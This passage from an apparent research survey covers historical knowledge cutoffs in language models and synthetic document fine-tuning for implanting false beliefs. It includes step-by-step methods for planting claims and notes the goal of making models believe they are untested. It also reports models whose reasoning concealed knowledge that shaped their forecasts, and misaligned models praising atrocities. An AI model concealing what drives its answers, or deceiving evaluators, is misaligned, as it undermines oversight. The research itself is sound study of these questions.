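Models consistently leaked less when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told to assume that today was that date. They also leaked less when the limit came before the question than after it. Most historical personas use the weaker wording, because they place the character in a year and leave the model to infer what is off limits. Someone writing a persona can easily add an explicit rule and put it before the question.

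Ding and colleagues also tried fine-tuning. They had GPT-5.4 examine answers for facts from after the cutoff, explain each violation and give a verdict, then trained smaller models to write these critiques. They reasoned that whether an answer is acceptable always depends on the date. This training cut leakage in Qwen2.5 7B from 76.8% to 0.8%, while training on correct answers cut it only to 35.5%. The rate may be so low partly because the model stopped making reasonable guesses. The gains on encyclopedia-style descriptions were smaller but are easier to interpret. The share of claims that leaked later information fell from 21.8% to 14.0%, and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.2%. When the critiques checked only whether claims were true, leakage barely changed, at 22.0%, as one would expect, because leaked facts are usually true.

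### Pretending not to know and never having known

A model that avoids the forbidden answer may still not behave like one that never knew it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by giving nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Of these questions, 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had to pretend not to know the answers. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, so the models didn't know them.

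The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score

B = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If pretending worked, the models would score about the same on both groups. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between them. It worked best on business questions, closing 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, closing 33%, perhaps because the training data covers elections and wars so heavily.

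Li and colleagues give good evidence that the later questions were not simply harder. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, a negligible difference. The researchers also compared the models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within the training period of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that neither model could know about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

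When told to reason before forecasting, the models avoided any explicit reference to later facts in over 98% of cases, but their forecasts were still too accurate for models without that knowledge. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, a Gemini model reasoned that such ceasefires are rare and suggested 10% to 20% as a rough starting point. It then forecast 4%, and there was no ceasefire. This forecast alone proves little, since a careful person might also have gone lower, but the same advantage appeared across the whole set. Someone checking whether a historical character is using later knowledge therefore can't rely on its explanations.

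Despite their success on the Tokyo question, reasoning models had the largest remaining gap in the forecasting study, 0.086 compared with 0.064 for the others, even though their explanations were the cleanest. Gao and colleagues tested whether a model would switch to another answer, while Li and colleagues tested whether the outcome still influenced a probability. A model could switch its answer and still let the outcome influence its probabilities. The forecasting study included only three reasoning models, so the difference between the groups may not hold for others.

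### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on texts from before an event has no knowledge of it to suppress. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters (weights) and a cutoff of 1913. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from digitised books in Harvard's library. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a smaller model, with 1.2 billion parameters, trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875, over a third of which are parliamentary and legal documents. Grigorian and Yaghoobian write that a modern model has to "pretend" not to know about the airplane, while TimeCapsule "cannot know".

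That holds only if no later text gets in, and scanned books contain a surprising amount of it, such as library ownership stamps, catalogue notes and website addresses. Luo and colleagues removed as much of this as they could with automatic rules. Teaching the model to follow instructions could let in more, because the example answers normally come from living people or modern models. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues built every answer from a passage written before 1913, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou".

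Grigorian and Yaghoobian report that no year after 1875 appears in their corpus. But a search for years would miss other modern material. Luo and colleagues note that an earlier model from the same project still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

It is safer to test the finished model too. Luo and colleagues first measured how much descriptions of historical events surprised it, in bits per byte:

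BPB = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

On a measure of how unpredictable the text was to the model, TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. A modern Llama model showed no such rise over the same period. The increase suggests that the cutoff generally holds, but an average can't rule out individual leaks. The researchers therefore asked about 1,744 events and had a judge model check whether each answer contained the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question.

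The version of TypewriterLM that leaked most passed this check for 0.1% of events after 1913, or about one event in 1,168, and for 0.6% under a looser rule that required only a correct extra detail. But it passed for only 6.2% of events before 1913, or 20.3% under the looser rule, so its low scores on later events are partly due to poor recall. TimeCapsule leaked nothing, but it also failed the strict check on every event before 1875, so the test provides almost no evidence about its cutoff.

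One of the leaks that Luo and colleagues found in TypewriterLM was the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. They traced it to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The library's catalogue dated the whole series by its first volume, so the later volumes passed the filter. Checking each volume's date separately would help avoid this in similar corpora.

Leaving out modern text makes a model much less capable. On easy school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3 4B, a smaller modern model. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation, they scored 36.1% and 65.9%, respectively. Some of this gap comes from the modern language of the tests. When the researchers rewrote about 2,000 HellaSwag questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen3's fell to 54.0%,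 but Qwen3 remained well ahead.

TimeCapsule is weaker still. It predicts unseen Victorian prose better than GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on modern text, with a perplexity of 37.6 compared with 68.8. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better.) But the modern Mistral 7B reached 16.5 on the same prose. Size and breadth of training helped more in predicting Victorian English than training only on Victorian texts.

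When prompted about a computer, TimeCapsule wrote about a right lung that was "enlarged and hypertrophied". Grigorian and Yaghoobian see a historical logic in this, with computing linked to mortality statistics and those to disease. A simpler explanation is that the word was unfamiliar to a small model, which then produced the kind of medical prose that makes up 7% of its corpus. Testing it on invented words as well would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a real lack of knowledge about computers does not make the model answer as a thoughtful Victorian would if someone mentioned one.

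### Prompted, fine-tuned and historical models compared

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a test that compares all three approaches. Its 866 questions draw on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, mostly by little-known authors. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. The historically trained model was Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text written before 1931. The test did not include TypewriterLM or TimeCapsule.

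The table shows some of the scores, out of 100, for answers the models wrote freely. "Knowledge" includes inference and questions nobody could have answered at the time. "Passages" covers short pieces of prose, verse or dialogue that had to suit the context. For "period style", a classifier estimated when each answer seemed to have been written, and the score reflects how well these dates matched the intended ones.

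| Model | Approach | Knowledge | Passages | Period style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | Historical training | 22.6 | 32.9 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 65.0 | 26.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompt | 68.9 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | Fine-tuning on period text | 62.7 | 53.8 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | Prompt | 92.3 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Prompt | 96.1 | 71.4 | 99.3 |

Prompted modern models are clearly the most accurate. They also seem able to keep to a date limit when a question tests it directly. One question, set in 1924, is about the main advantage of an antenna that did not exist until the 1940s, and the correct reply is "insufficient information". The knowledge group has 234 questions, 62 of them of this kind. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 on the group, so it can have failed at most about nine of the 62. However, the prompt suggested this reply for anything unanswerable at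 the time, and forecasts like those in Li and colleagues' study would be a harder test.

Chronologic has no separate score for social perspective, but many of the passages depend on it. In one question, the model must judge how important Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India from the viewpoint of an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. The historian's own text credits Indians who had founded a college long before Macaulay intervened. A British commission's 1882 report credits Macaulay, so it serves as a wrong answer from the same country and roughly the same era.

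To check whether models use the context, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same questions with the contexts shuffled. Its score for passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its other scores for content fell by about six or seven points. The model was therefore using the context, but shuffling changes the date and country as well as the social position, so the drop can't be attributed to perspective alone. They ran this check on only one prompted model, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning or historical training makes a model more sensitive to who is supposed to be speaking.

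Fine-tuning helped most with style. After training on 340 examples from period books, GPT-4.1 matched the intended dates almost perfectly. Its score for being hard to tell from a human writer, as judged by another classifier, rose from 11.9 to 88.4. No other model scored above 33, though Underwood and colleagues advise against giving this measure much weight because fine-tuning can improve it so easily. GPT-4.1 did worse on substance. Its score for filling gaps in a text fell from 65.6 to 38.9, and its knowledge score also fell. The score for its passages rose by about ten points, slightly less than the 11 that the researchers treat as a significant difference.

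Talkie-1930's style was good but no better than that of the newest prompted models. Training a model only on old text doesn't teach it to distinguish the style of 1840 from that of 1920. Talkie-1930's training text covers a century and probably contains more from the later decades, so its writing tends to sound too modern when a prompt asks for an earlier style.

Underwood and colleagues also compared the probability that open models gave to authentic period answers and to wrong or anachronistic ones, and on this measure the historical model does lead. On gap-filling questions, the base version of Talkie-1930 preferred the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the much larger Qwen2.5 72B. Fine-tuning on period books raised the smaller Qwen2.5 7B from 8.6% to 36.2%. This measure matters to a historian who wants to know how likely a statement was in 1880, rather than to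 read one plausible answer, but none of the models is accurate enough for that yet.

Even the best models have the most room to improve on the passages. The models score at most about 72 on a scale where authentic answers would average 90. They tend to exaggerate the period, using "thee" and "thou" too often and making women too pious. A Claude model judged the passages, so the test includes no Anthropic models. Its rankings agreed with human readers' rankings 69% of the time, about as often as the readers agreed with each other.

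Reasoning models could often recognise the problem in their own work, choosing an authentic answer over one of their own weak ones 71% to 84% of the time. They resemble the role-playing models that knew what a character couldn't hear but used it anyway. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be made by having models reflect on their answers, rather than by keeping them ignorant. This could work well for a museum guide or a character in a novel. It would not help a researcher who wants to know what a model could have predicted in 1913, because a model that reflects on its answers still knows that war broke out in 1914.

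## Testing a false belief by challenge and by its consequences

A builder can try to change what a model treats as true instead of asking it to set its knowledge aside. If safety researchers could make a model believe that nobody was testing it, they could see how it behaves when it has no reason to act differently for testers. The result would mean little if the model were only pretending to believe this.

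Many models will repeat a false claim they don't believe, so repetition alone doesn't show belief. A model with "cakes bake at 450°F" in its system prompt can copy the figure from there. A model fine-tuned on that one sentence may learn to produce it when someone asks about oven temperatures but still write 350°F in a recipe.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) present a fuller test in *Believe It or Not*. They define belief depth as how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge learned in ordinary pretraining, and measure three aspects of it. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that involve it only indirectly. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the claim when reflecting on it or being challenged. Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

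They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, usually implanted one claim at a time, and chose 24 false claims in four classes.

| Class | Number of claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
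| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science, mathematics or history |

The cake claim is in the egregious class. In its full version, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

Developers can estimate in advance how hard a claim will be to implant. Document fine-tuning worked better when the unmodified model had given more probability to the false answer in a two-option question (r² was near 0.6 on most measures). The model's rating of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well.

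### Three ways to implant a claim

The easiest method is a persuasive prompt. Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts for each claim, making them as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

Another method edits the weights directly. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which finds a layer that stores a fact and changes its weights so that the same subject leads to a new object. For example, "the optimal temperature for cake baking is" should now lead to 450°F instead of 350°F. This suits one-line facts, but they wanted to implant whole stories, so they had to break each one into many short edits. An edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" gave the model too little context to connect it with the other edits, and adding context made the edit less precise. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore come partly from using it for a task it was not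 designed for.

Document fine-tuning, which papers call synthetic document finetuning, works as follows:

1. The researchers write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the description can settle whether the length of the year changes.
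2. A model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then thinks of specific documents of each type and writes them, at about 500 tokens each.
3. A model criticises and revises each document.
4. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mix 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts.
5. Using LoRA, they fine-tune the model to predict all this text, as in pretraining, but leave the tag itself out of the training loss.

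Generating the documents for one claim with Claude Haiku 3.5 cost about $80. The model usually began to believe the claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and adding more helped most with egregious claims. Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes several changes to the standard recipe, so others who use the method will probably need to adapt it too.

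Using varied documents helped a great deal, but only on some tests. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context instead, it did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions that relied on the claim indirectly. This is good evidence that direct questions are a poor test, because they gave nearly the same result for shallow and deep versions of the same belief. Realism mattered much less than variety. Attributing the documents to real institutions, invented ones or none made little difference, but making them more consistent with the universe context helped a lot.

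The tag and the web texts are meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. One model learned from its documents that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials. Without these precautions, such a model could mention Relyvrio to a user who asked about careers in healthcare policy. The precautions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Models also tended to reveal the implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, probably because the generated documents used words like "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web text does.

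### Following the claim to its consequences

Slocum and colleagues tested generality with three kinds of prompt, none of which asked about the claim itself. In a downstream task, the model wrote code for a smart oven or built a web page with a cake recipe, and the researchers checked which temperature it used. A question about causal implications might ask what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. The third kind asked for a Fermi estimate, which is a rough calculation from several assumptions, of a quantity such as a bakery's yearly budget for maintaining its equipment. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that holds the cake claim should give a higher figure.

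Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true fact better. If F answers fitted the false claim and T fitted the true fact, then

implanted belief rate = F / (F + T)

and ambiguous answers did not count. What makes an answer ambiguous differed between tests. In Fermi estimates, an answer that mentioned neither version was ambiguous, but in causal questions it generally counted as true. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers rely on 450°F, 10 rely on 350°F and 60 give no temperature. The rate is 75% under the Fermi rule and 30% under the causal rule. Rates from different tests are therefore not comparable, though rates for different methods on the same test are.

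Prompting and document fine-tuning both worked well. The models used the implanted claims in downstream tasks and in reasoning several steps removed from the claims, although they used egregious claims less reliably in the downstream tasks. Direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) supports this with a separate test on 2,178 records of public figures' opinions. It found that current editing techniques often made only superficial changes, and that the evidence a model generated after editing did not match the edited opinion.

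For claims about events after the cutoff, high rates are weaker evidence of a trained-in belief. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events, and the false version was usually that nothing of the kind had happened, so even the unmodified model often gave answers that fitted it. On open questions about these events, the unmodified model declined to answer half the time and the document-trained model 20% of the time. The rates exclude these refusals.

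One set of transcripts shows why it helps to check the result of an estimate as well as its wording. The implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, and the task was to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. The document-trained model cited the claim as a reason for high demand and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the edited model, which did not use the claim. Single estimates vary a lot by chance, so this example proves nothing about the methods in general. But a judge looking for mentions of the claim could count the prompted model as believing it, even though the claim had no visible effect on the model's total.

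### Challenging the claim

If prompting and document fine-tuning do equally well on generality, something else has to separate them. Slocum and colleagues tried three kinds of pressure.

In one test, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the model that it had just been trained on a false claim and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They then asked an open question, such as how hot an oven should be for a cake. In another test, they showed the model a text that agreed with the claim, such as an answer recommending 450°F, and asked what was false in it. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 debated the model over four turns, pointing out contradictions that followed from the claim.

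Document-trained models mostly kept to their claims in all three, except for some of the egregious ones, while prompted models often gave theirs up. For example, Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but the document-trained model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48% when told to doubt its training. Given the same instruction, the prompted model said that voters had defeated it. When asked to criticise a text containing the claim, the prompted model also gave the real share of votes against, 59%. It therefore still had access to the true result, and a short instruction was enough for it to give that result.

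In the debate, the document-trained model defended the claim with details from its documents, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic", but didn't state what had really happened. The opponent had mostly argued that the story was odd, for example that such a narrow win could hardly lead to an immediate ban. A model that concedes to this kind of argument may simply be agreeable. A debate is therefore better evidence when the model replaces the false claim with the true one than when it only apologises.

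A model's defend rate is the share of cases in which it stands by a claim after a challenge. Interpreting it requires knowing how the model responds when someone challenges a true claim. Slocum and colleagues gave document-trained models a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the true version, and belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. But when the search returned the false version to the unmodified model, its belief in facts it had learned in pretraining fell by about as much. Giving in to detailed evidence therefore does not show that a belief was shallow, though an agent with real web access could lose an implanted belief quite quickly.

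### One claim, two answers

The inverse cube law of gravity shows how far the tests can disagree about a single model. Real gravity weakens with the square of the distance r between two masses, and the implanted version weakens with its cube:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²  (true)  F = G m₁m₂ / r³  (implanted)

If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the implanted one. The document-trained model used the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text stating that law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. Whether the training appears to have worked therefore depends on which test is used.

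Other egregious claims were fragile in the same way. Belief in them fell greatly when the models were asked to critique an answer that agreed with the claim, and sometimes fell further when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. Belief also held up poorly when the models saw full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side and had to choose. The models evidently still knew the true fact after training, but only the right question brought it out. More training on the false version strengthens belief only up to a point. For a false claim about programmers' comments, the belief rate on open questions was 80% with 40,000 different documents but only 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training.

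### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to detect conflicts between a claim and its other knowledge. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and six claims (two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes). They told the model to question its own knowledge and look for contradictions, and varied the amount of reasoning in four ways. They asked for 0 to 30 steps, asked for more or less rigorous analysis, told the model to think for between five seconds and a working day, or forced it to use an exact number of tokens.

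None of these consistently reduced belief in the implanted claims. In one example, the model's reasoning compared the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F with the implanted figure of 450°F and settled on 450°F. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches tended to be towards the truth for egregious claims and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones.

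The test went up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mainly repeated itself. Current reasoning models can work productively for far longer on hard problems, so this limit may not hold for them. Slocum and colleagues also note that training rarely rewards a model for questioning its own factual beliefs, and a model trained to do so might behave differently. Across several model families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models held the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

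### What the truth probes showed

A model could pass every test of behaviour and still represent the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained truth probes on 200 statements about ordinary things, such as whether a named airline is a company, and applied them to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false, so for the cake claim it would have to classify "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false.

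Both prompting and document fine-tuning did this for most claims outside the egregious class, but the same prompted models dropped their claims when told to doubt them. The prompting result fits the finding of Lampinen and colleagues that a prompt can invert a probe's readings during a conversation, though Sturgeon and colleagues found only a small effect when they ran such tests on prompted historical personas. Adding the instruction to doubt lowered the probe's readings much more for prompted models than for document-trained ones. A reading taken without a challenge therefore can't be used to distinguish a belief that will last from one that depends on the prompt.

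Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test called adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained a new probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, including implanted ones, and tested it on the remaining one. A probe trained this way has a good chance of finding a single direction in the activations that marks implanted falsehoods as false, if one exists.

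The adversarial probes detected most of the false claims. They missed all of the document-trained claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The researchers could not find a linear difference between these implanted falsehoods and real knowledge.

The probe may have caught some claims for reasons other than the model's disbelief. The implanted true claims were included to keep it from just detecting generated text, and without them it did catch more of the before-cutoff claims. But it may still have relied on other quirks of the documents. The researchers broke the probe's direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into more interpretable features. Some features concerned falsehoods and conspiracy theories, as expected. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal and conventional. The documents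 often presented their claims as surprising, so the probe may have partly detected surprise.

### Believing and pretending

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that document fine-tuning only teaches a model to play someone who holds the claim. It adds that checking an implanted belief is no easier than checking any other belief a model might have. Both checks depend on the same tests, and the model's answers can change with the context.

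To try to rule out pretence, Slocum and colleagues gave an unmodified model the false universe context and told it to pretend that everything in it was true. This model did well on open and multiple-choice questions, so those questions can't separate belief from pretence. Its score fell when it was prompted to scrutinise its reasoning and in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm. In the harm scenarios, document-trained models kept to their subtle and before-cutoff claims much more often. These scenarios are a useful test because they give the model a reason to stop pretending, although a model could also be willing to keep up a harmful role.

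In a further experiment, more relevant to training a persona, the researchers added a notice to every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the egregious claims. The models learned the other claims anyway, even though they could recognise the notice when asked. The researchers then trained on conversations, each with a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model no longer held the claims at all.

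Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed the role the model was playing and left its ordinary beliefs alone. The persona selection model gives a similar explanation. An honest assistant told to pretend would write the same false answers, so those answers are no evidence that it believes them. A builder who labels training data as a performance will probably get a model that only acts as if it holds the belief, which is fine for a game character but not for an experiment on beliefs. The same instruction to pretend was less effective in documents than in conversations.

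### A partial replication

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reran much of this on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Their work is not fully independent, since both studies came out of the same Anthropic fellowship programme and Roger helped to develop document fine-tuning. They trained 25 models on one false claim each, with 10,000 documents per claim. They also trained a single model on documents about many claims, with each document's claim in a tag in the prompt. They hoped this model would believe any new claim put in the tag.

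They confirmed that a model maintains a claim best under challenge when it has been fine-tuned on documents about that claim alone. In their push-back test, a user asks about the claim, then asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative references contradict it. The model passes only if it asserts the claim at the start and again after both objections. A low score can therefore mean either that the model gave in or that it never accepted the claim, so it would help to report the two separately.

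Slocum and colleagues had found that prompting worked well, but in Sutradhar and Roger's tests the original model, with a claim in its prompt, scored close to zero on downstream tasks, both causal implications and Fermi estimates. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Sutradhar and Roger failed any answer that named the prompt as the source of the claim, even in the model's written reasoning, and the original model nearly always named it when it went along with a claim. Slocum and colleagues checked only which version of the world the answer fitted. Their prompts were also the best of 20 attempts at persuasion, while Sutradhar and Roger used a bare statement. The stricter rule seems better for judging belief, since someone who says "according to the notes I was given" has not adopted the claim as their own belief.

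The single model trained on many claims came close to the separate models on causal questions and Fermi estimates, except when the claims were about events after the cutoff. Slocum and colleagues had found such claims the easiest to implant, but this model had no memory of the events and tended to attribute them to the prompt. On simple questions about claims it had not trained on, its score rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training claims and 0.86 with 10,000, although the test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt raised some scores further, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt.

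For that reason they also examined activations with a Jacobian lens, which converts the activity in a middle layer into the words that this activity makes more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. These words were rare when a document-trained model dealt with the false claim it was trained on, but more common when it dealt with a false claim it had not trained on. They were also common when the original model had a false claim in its prompt. This disagrees with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose standard probes classified most prompted claims as true, but the two studies used different models, prompts and measures. The original model would also not assert the claims itself, so it was processing text that another model had written, which could have increased the signs of disbelief.

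Sutradhar and Roger found a side effect that tests of belief depth would miss. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and calculated

separation = average p(real) for 24 real things − average p(real) for 24 fictional ones

A score of 1 means that the model perfectly separates real things from fictional ones. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and newly invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on a single false claim lost much of their ability to make this distinction, while the model trained on many claims kept most of it. Scores on general tests of knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed for either, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice the damage. It is not yet known whether mixing ordinary web text into the training data would prevent it.

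The researchers also gave a model false claims about its own situation, such as whether it is being tested, which is the use that motivates much of this work. In these early experiments, putting the claim in the tag worked no better than putting it in an ordinary system prompt. For these claims, the researchers measured only the model's behaviour and do not say that it believed them.

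## Reading what the model treats as true while it plays a character

A model prompted to play Charles Darwin will assert false beliefs that come with the role, such as that light travels through an aether, even though nobody has implanted them. Researchers can test these beliefs in the same ways as implanted ones. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for 15 historical personas, and their results depend heavily on how the model acquired the persona.

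### Separating truth from the character's opinion

Darwin believed many things that are true. If a probe gives a high score to "species evolve by natural selection" while the model plays Darwin, the score could reflect either the truth or Darwin's opinion. The researchers therefore used statements that differ in both respects. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
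|---|---|---|
| False today | Period belief: the luminiferous aether transmits light | Matched falsehood: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Period truth: species evolve by natural selection | Rejected truth: the continents drift across the Earth |

A language model wrote 120 statements of each kind for each persona, half about the persona's own field and half about general knowledge of the time. The main comparison is between period beliefs and matched falsehoods. Both are false today and cover similar topics, so if a persona affects them differently, the likely reason is that the character believed only the first kind.

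The researchers trained their probes on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements. Prompts and examples leave the weights alone, so for those personas they used the original model's probe. They trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction. To compare models, they rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1:

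z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

Here s is the probe's raw score for a statement, and m_F and m_T are the model's average scores for false and true statements. If false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a claim that scores −1 has z = 0.2. The lift is the change in z that training causes.

In both behavioural tests, the researchers wrote the claim into the conversation as if the model had already asserted it. In the challenge test, the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model classifies the answer as defending the claim, retracting it, hedging or making no sense, and only a clear defence counts towards the defend rate. In the reasoning test, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. For example, after a statement about the aether, the user might ask whether light could cross perfectly empty space.

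### How far each kind of training moved the model

As well as personas, Sturgeon and colleagues tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were trained only to write insecure code and then claimed, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Sturgeon and colleagues produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. Their Llama model then gave misaligned answers to open questions 6% of the time, up from 0%.

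The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Statements used for the lift | Probe lift | Defend rate | Consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Period beliefs | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | Period beliefs | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning produced the most convincing characters in the tests of uptake, but these models easily gave up their characters' period beliefs. In one example, a model fine-tuned to play Darwin said that the aether fills all of space. When the user objected, it answered, "I confess I am no physicist", and said it should not have spoken with such certainty.

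That answer could also be good acting, because the Darwin prompt asks for a modest man who acknowledges uncertainty. But modesty alone can't explain why the fine-tuned personas, faced with the same objection, defended 65% of their period truths, 14% of their period beliefs and 0.5% of matched falsehoods. A character who was only modest would retract natural selection about as readily as the aether. The model's own knowledge evidently affects which of the character's opinions it defends when challenged.

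After character training, the model defended period beliefs 62% of the time, about as often as the fine-tuned personas defended period truths. It defended 13.5% of matched falsehoods, so it had not started defending every claim. The smaller Qwen3 8B also defended period beliefs more often after character training (42%) than after persona fine-tuning (17%), and its lift was higher (0.09 versus 0.04).

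The emergent misalignment results are partly a check on the probe. Their lift of 0.28 shows that fine-tuning can move the probe's scores. If no training had moved them, the small lift from persona fine-tuning might only have meant that the probe was insensitive.

### Why the rows of the table are hard to compare

The study tested emergent misalignment with different statements than it used for the personas. A model playing Darwin had to defend the aether, while the misaligned model had to defend, for example, the claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities was reasonable. Some of the statements used for misalignment express approval more than fact. "Joseph Stalin was a great leader" is false only if one accepts a moral judgment, and a probe trained on the locations of cities may not measure the same thing on such a statement.

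The figures in the last row don't all cover the same statements either. The lift averages the two groups of statements about atrocities. The defend rate and the reasoning score cover 390 statements in 13 groups, which include plain errors such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Plain errors had a lift of only about 0.01, but the misaligned model often defended them too. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude in an appendix that the behavioural test detects general rigidity rather than anything specific to misalignment.

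The rigidity is odd because the model defended only 35% of the ordinary truths it had asserted. Training on bad advice may teach a model to defend false statements in particular. Either way, the 56% figure does not show that the model had come to believe 56% of the claims.

The character training figure also needs an adjustment. It measures how much further period beliefs moved than matched falsehoods at layer 30 of the model, while the emergent misalignment figure comes from layer 56. At layer 56, the character training figure is 0.20.

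Layer 56 is also the more reliable of the two. The researchers trained the probes on plain text but applied them to text in chat format. In a check on the original model, the layer 56 probe still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time, while probes at layers 24 to 30 did no better than chance. Character training therefore probably comes closer to emergent misalignment than the table suggests.

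### The selective protection of period beliefs

Giving the model a persona through a prompt lowered its raw probe scores for every kind of statement, including plain truths. At layer 30, the average score fell by 1.88 for matched falsehoods but only by 0.91 for period beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference a protection gap:

gap = (change for period beliefs) − (change for matched falsehoods) = −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97

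These are raw scores, so the gap can't be compared with the lifts in the table. At layer 56, which is more reliable, the gap was 0.86 for system prompts, 0.46 for 32 example facts, 0.93 for persona fine-tuning (together with its system prompt) and 0.56 for character training. With each method, the gap was positive for at least 14 of the 15 personas.

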